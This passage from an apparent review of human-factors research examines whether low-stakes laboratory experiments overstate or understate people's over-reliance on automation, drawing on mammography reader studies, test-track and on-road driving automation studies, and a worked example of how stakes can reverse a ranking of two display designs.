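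The virtual-height task could test whether time pressure explains why people followed the robot. An experimenter could add a countdown after which the capsule gives way, and have the aid give wrong diagnoses on a few trials. If time pressure is the explanation, participants at 70 metres should lose most of their extra caution once the countdown starts, and follow more of the wrong diagnoses than participants at the same height without a countdown.

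## Whether low stakes overstate or understate reliance

People who use automation at work usually have more to lose from missing a failure than students who take part in experiments for course credit. If this makes workers check the automation more, laboratory experiments overstate over-reliance. But some other differences between laboratories and workplaces encourage participants to check more than workers do.

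### Why low stakes might overstate reliance

If people check only when it seems worth the effort, participants paid a flat fee will skip some checks that they would make if a miss could get them fired or injure someone. They will then over-rely on the automation more than workers doing the same task.

Several experiments support this argument. People followed fewer wrong suggestions about mazes when a correct answer was worth more, and students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy. People using decision automation opened more readings on a high virtual ramp than on a low one. In *Adaptive automation*, an experiment with distracted drivers, participants received a score for a secondary task but no penalty for leaving their lane. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have concentrated on the secondary task more than they would in real life.

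A worker whose equipment almost never fails may have less reason to check it than a student whose aid fails on one event in eight, even though the worker has more to lose. This is the strongest objection to the argument that low-stakes studies overstate reliance. Higher stakes also do little for people who look at the evidence and misjudge it. The argument is therefore most convincing for tasks in which failures are fairly common at work and a quick look reveals them.

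Over-reliance occurs even when lives are at stake. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* describes a 2018 crash in Phoenix, in which a self-driving Uber vehicle killed a pedestrian while its backup driver was watching television on her phone. Investigators have also cited over-reliance in crashes of cars with Level 2 automation, which controls steering and speed but needs the driver's constant supervision. The Uber crash is weaker evidence about people whose own safety is at stake, because the pedestrian was in far more danger than the backup driver.

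### Why laboratories might understate it

The opposite argument is that laboratory studies understate reliance because they give participants more reason to watch for failures. The students in Skitka's study were warned that the aid could be wrong, then met 12 automation failures in just over an hour. In *How Can I Trust You?*, an experiment on driving automation, each of the 40 drivers experienced a failure in the last of three 15-minute drives. A worker with good equipment may go for months without one. Participants also know that a researcher is recording what they do, and may guess that the study is about catching the automation's mistakes.

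Working conditions, however, can discourage checking. A deadline leaves less time for checks, a manager may count finished cases but not verified ones, and a worker may follow an aid because that choice will be easier to defend. Workers may also check less after years without a failure. If these pressures reduce checking more than the greater losses from a mistake at work increase it, workers will check less than participants do, and laboratory studies will underestimate over-reliance.

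Pressure at work does not always make people miss problems, though. *Systematic review* (Boone, Halligan and colleagues, 2011) describes a study of five radiologists before and after they began reading mammograms in intensive batches. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 20.1 to 16.2 per cent, but their cancer detection rate did not change significantly. Cancer is so rare in screening that a moderate drop in detection could have gone unnoticed, even with about 9,500 patients.

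Workplaces also have safeguards, such as regular tests for pilots and second readers for mammograms. An automation error can make a stronger impression on a motorway than on a laboratory screen. A Tesla driver interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* reported not using the automation for about a month after the car suddenly braked from 80 to about 40 miles an hour in perfect weather. Nobody could overlook that error, but people may not notice when an alarm wrongly stays silent.

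A more basic reply is that planted failures, warnings and observers are separate from low stakes. An experimenter could plant a single failure, omit the warning and leave the room without changing anyone's pay. These features support the claim that laboratories understate reliance, but not that low stakes do.

Low stakes could raise reliance while other laboratory conditions lower it by more. In Skitka's experiment, students with an automated aid missed about 41 per cent of the events it did not announce. Suppose that real consequences alone would reduce this to 25 per cent, and that the rarer failures and tighter deadlines of real work would then raise it to 50 per cent. Low stakes would have overstated the miss rate by 16 percentage points, but the laboratory as a whole would have understated it by 9. In that case, adding only a realistic penalty to the experiment would make its result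 a worse estimate of the miss rate at work.

### The same radiologists in the clinic and the laboratory

To isolate the effect of consequences, researchers would have to compare the same people doing the same task with and without consequences. *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos, Cohen and colleagues, 2008) came fairly close. Nine experienced radiologists rated mammograms that they had previously read in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had read there. The researchers compared these ratings with the original clinical decisions on whether to recall each woman for further tests. A missed cancer in the clinic could delay a woman's treatment and a needless recall could frighten her, but a mistake in the laboratory affected no patient because the clinical decisions had already been made.

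The radiologists performed better in the clinic on average (p = .035), and their performance varied less between radiologists there (p < .01). Both results would make sense if all nine took care in the clinic but only some of them did in the laboratory. If skilled professionals read less carefully when no patient depends on the result, laboratory participants may also check automation less carefully.

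However, the experiment did not test that, because the researchers did not plant errors in an aid's advice or measure whether radiologists followed it. Someone reading carelessly might accept everything an aid recommends, but might just as easily ignore the aid and miss the problem. Poorer performance in the laboratory does not show which would happen.

Another difference is that the radiologists had computer-aided diagnosis, software that helps them read the images, only in the clinic (Soh, Lee and colleagues, 2013, *Screening Mammography*). Some of their advantage there may therefore have come from the automation. If so, the comparison partly shows the benefit of relying on an aid, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about over-reliance from it.

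Soh and colleagues tried to remove such differences and found the opposite tendency. For each of ten expert readers in New South Wales, they assembled a separate set of 200 mammograms that the reader had reported on in the previous five years. Five readers read their sets twice, once at their usual workplace and once in a laboratory, with the patients' earlier images available both times. The other five read theirs in a laboratory without the earlier images. Readers generally performed better in the test than they had in clinical practice. The difference was significant in four of the 15 comparisons, all in favour of the test.

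The way the researchers chose the cases could explain this result, which otherwise suggests that people do better when nothing depends on the outcome. The researchers found too few missed cancers to fill five of the sets as planned. The other five sets each contained ten cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and ten that the same reader had missed, which fixed the reader's clinical detection rate at about 50 per cent. A reader with a 70 per cent chance of catching each of these cancers on any occasion would catch about 14 of the 20 on a second reading, an apparent improvement of 20 percentage points with no change in care. An improvement of this size is plausible, because five other experts who read one of these sets in the laboratory had a median detection rate of 70 per cent.

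The agreement between readings is more informative. Soh and colleagues measured it with a coefficient that runs from 0 to 1. Agreement between clinical decisions and tests with the earlier images was 0.72 at the workplace and 0.73 in the laboratory. When the five other experts read the same set twice under identical laboratory conditions, their agreement with themselves was slightly higher, at 0.77. Removing the patients' welfare from the decision therefore changed the readers' judgements little more than asking them again did.

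The similar results at the workplace and in the laboratory also suggest that the room itself has little effect. *Radiologist Self-training* examined 562 test readings by 335 Australian radiologists, some at workshops and others at their own clinics, and found no significant difference in overall performance between the two. The radiologists were not randomly assigned to a location, but the result makes it less likely that an unfamiliar setting explains why Gur and colleagues found poorer performance in the laboratory.

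Some of these gaps are more likely due to differences in information than in stakes. Boone and colleagues describe a study by Rutter and Taplin in which 27 radiologists detected more cancers and raised fewer false alarms in routine practice than on a test. The radiologists may have taken more care in practice, but Soh and colleagues note that they also had ultrasound and magnified images, which the test did not provide. In a study by Meining and colleagues, two specialists diagnosed cancers less accurately from recorded ultrasound examinations than they had in practice. The gap shrank when they received the patients' earlier results, even though this information did not raise the stakes.

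The frequency of disease may matter too. Test sets usually contain far more cancers than screening does. In the sets Soh and colleagues designed, up to 10 per cent of women had cancer, compared with about 0.7 per cent in screening. Boone and colleagues found only three studies that varied this frequency. In one, radiologists' detection rate for blood clots in the lungs rose from 60 to 75 per cent when the share of patients with clots rose from 20 to 60 per cent. That fits the argument that frequent failures make laboratory participants more vigilant, but the study had only six readers and 24 cases. A larger study of chest X-rays, with 14 readers, found no significant effect when the frequency of abnormalities varied between 2 and 28 per cent.

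### Danger on a test track and on the road

Studies in real cars test reliance more directly and put participants in some physical danger. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Participants supervised highly reliable driving automation for 30 minutes while following another vehicle. That vehicle then moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to intervene to avoid a collision.

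Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) still crashed while looking at the obstacle. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be between about 19 and 39 per cent. Explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent these crashes. Victor and colleagues conclude that looking at the threat is not enough and that drivers need to understand that they must act.

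These crashes weaken the argument that low stakes overstate reliance. The drivers had already looked, so greater danger could not have helped by making them look. It might have made them brake sooner if they had doubts about the car, but not if they were confident it would stop.

However, the drivers may not have felt in much danger. They knew they were on a test track and could reasonably assume that researchers would not let them be badly hurt. Some might have braked on a public road. A garbage bag also looks less dangerous than a stationary car, so drivers may have been less concerned about hitting it. The experiments show that people can over-rely on automation in a moving vehicle even when the obstacle is in plain view, but without a matching simulator group, they do not show how much the physical danger affected that reliance.

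In *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022) studied 30 drivers on public roads near Delft and Rotterdam, where a mistake could have injured them or someone else. Participants drove a Toyota Corolla with and without adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the traffic ahead, and a system that helps keep the car centred in its lane. An experimenter in the back seat asked for trust ratings every 40 seconds, and participants reported moments of risk by squeezing a sensor on the thumb.

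The drivers seemed engaged. They overrode the steering support 3.1 times a minute, and while using the cruise control they kept a foot on or above the pedals 65.8 per cent of the time. They expected to monitor the road about as much as in manual driving, or slightly more. Stapel and colleagues suggest that real driving automation may harm monitoring less than some laboratory and simulator studies imply, which would support the view that low stakes overstate reliance.

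But driving the car required much of this engagement. Its steering support could not keep it in the lane without help and switched off if the driver stopped steering. Drivers experienced about 186 steering conflicts an hour, which constantly reminded them of the system's limits, whereas those on the test track had supervised a highly reliable system. These frequent problems could therefore explain the drivers' engagement even if the danger had no effect. The researchers also planted no failures, so they could not measure how many the drivers would have missed. Toyota funded the study and employed one of its three authors.

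The road study also shows that drivers in real danger do not always feel at risk. Drivers reported risk in only 3.2 per cent of the moments when they were less than 0.8 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. Half of them said they sometimes forgot to squeeze the sensor, so the true figure is probably higher. They reported risk more often, in 5.3 per cent of cases, when they were within three seconds of a collision at their current speed. Stapel and colleagues infer that drivers notice an imminent collision more readily than the hidden danger of following too closely.

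On a questionnaire, the drivers' average perceived risk was 36 per cent of the way up the scale. In the laboratory experiment by Sato and colleagues, participants who had received no threat scored about 45 per cent of the way up their scale, although they had only a joystick and four gauges to attend to. The questionnaires differed, so the scores do not show that the laboratory task felt more dangerous than a motorway. But people get used to familiar risks, and a driver who does not feel at risk has no more incentive to check than a participant who has nothing to lose. Researchers who move an experiment onto the road should therefore measure perceived stakes there too.

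None of the main comparisons changed the stakes alone.

| Study | Frequency of problems | Workload | Feedback | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gur and colleagues, clinic and laboratory | More abnormal cases in the test than in ordinary screening | Routine clinical work or a research session | Follow-up tests could expose mistakes in the clinic | The same nine radiologists |
| Soh and colleagues, clinic and test | Up to about 14 times as many cancers in the test | No time limit in the test | Second readers and audits in the clinic | The same ten experts, up to five years later |
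| Victor and colleagues, compared with simulators | One planted conflict after 30 minutes | Supervising the car, with reminders | Little sign of the system's limits before the conflict | Drivers willing to join a track experiment |
| Stapel and colleagues, compared with simulators | 3.1 steering conflicts a minute | Driving while rating trust and risk | Constant, through the steering wheel | 30 drivers, 18 with experience of adaptive cruise control |

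The two mammography studies compare the same people with and without consequences for patients, but they do not measure over-reliance. The driving studies examine reliance on automation but have no group that faced the same events without danger. Combining the two sets of studies does not show how stakes affect reliance, because the radiologists and drivers may have lapsed for different reasons.

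### Levels of reliance and differences between designs

A low-stakes experiment can rank two designs correctly even if it misstates how often people miss failures. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, drivers began to respond to hazards later with Level 2 automation than when driving manually. If the lack of danger slows both groups by half a second, the difference between them stays the same.

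This is a reasonable defence of low-stakes experiments, and it does not require the stakes to affect both designs equally. Let the difference between two designs be the miss rate with B minus the miss rate with A. Then

difference at high stakes = difference at low stakes + interaction

where the interaction is the amount by which raising the stakes changes the difference. The low-stakes experiment picks the wrong design only if the interaction has the opposite sign to the low-stakes difference and is larger. If B leads to 20 percentage points more misses at low stakes, higher stakes must reduce misses with B by over 20 points more than they reduce misses with A before the ranking reverses.

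An interaction that large is possible when the designs differ in how much effort a check takes. Suppose display A summarises the evidence and takes one second to read, while display B shows all of it and takes six seconds. People who do not check catch 30 per cent of failures with either display. Checking raises this to 50 per cent with A and 90 per cent with B. If the automation fails on 6 per cent of events, checking is worthwhile with A when a miss is worse than losing about 83 seconds, and with B when a miss is worse than losing about 167 seconds.

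| A miss is as bad as losing | Failures missed with A | Failures missed with B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 seconds | 70% | 70% |
| 100 seconds | 50% | 70% |
| 300 seconds | 50% | 10% |

If participants care little about misses, an experimenter will find no difference between the displays. If they care slightly more, A will seem better by 20 points. When a miss is as bad as losing 300 seconds, B is better by 40 points. The interaction, which is the change in A's advantage, is therefore −60 points, and the low-stakes ranking is wrong.

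High stakes at work do not guarantee this reversal. If the workplace automation fails on only one event in a thousand, checking A is worthwhile when a miss is as bad as losing more than 5,000 seconds, and checking B when it is as bad as losing more than 10,000. A worker for whom a miss is as bad as losing 6,000 seconds will check A but not B, like the participant in the middle row. The laboratory ranking is then right, even though the worker has 60 times as much to lose.

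The defence is safer when neither design depends on users choosing to do extra work. Larger figures on a display, for example, help people whatever the stakes. The defence is least safe for designs whose benefit depends on effort, such as explanations people have to read or raw data they have to open. These are common ways of trying to reduce over-reliance, so researchers running an unpaid experiment may reject a good design because participants had no reason to use it.

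The virtual ramp provides some evidence about real interactions. The greater height narrowed the gap in checking between the two kinds of automation by about a quarter. A change of that size would seldom alter an engineer's choice between two designs. But the study measured checking, so the result may not apply to missed failures.

The choice of measure can also undermine a ranking of designs. A researcher who measured only where drivers looked and whether they held the wheel would have judged the reminders on the test track a success, but many drivers crashed anyway. Experimenters who want a ranking to hold at work should therefore compare designs on missed failures as well as signs of attention.

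When a workplace adopts automation gradually, researchers can compare aided and unaided work at real stakes. HealthDay reported in 2004 on a study of more than 50,000 mammograms read by a radiologist alone and another 50,000 read by a radiologist with computer-aided detection. The study found no statistical difference between the two methods. The software is now old, and the result does not show how much the radiologists relied on it. They might have ignored its marks, or gained as much from the correct ones as they lost from the wrong ones. But an experimenter could give radiologists the same software in a laboratory and test whether aided and unaided reading also differed little there.

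Researchers without access to a workplace can test both designs at low and high stakes, with the same failure rate, warnings and workload, to see whether stakes change the difference between the designs. Detecting such an interaction takes about four times as many participants as detecting a difference of the same size between two designs. An experiment that needs 120 people to detect a difference between two displays would need about 480 to detect whether higher stakes change that difference by an amount as large as the difference itself.
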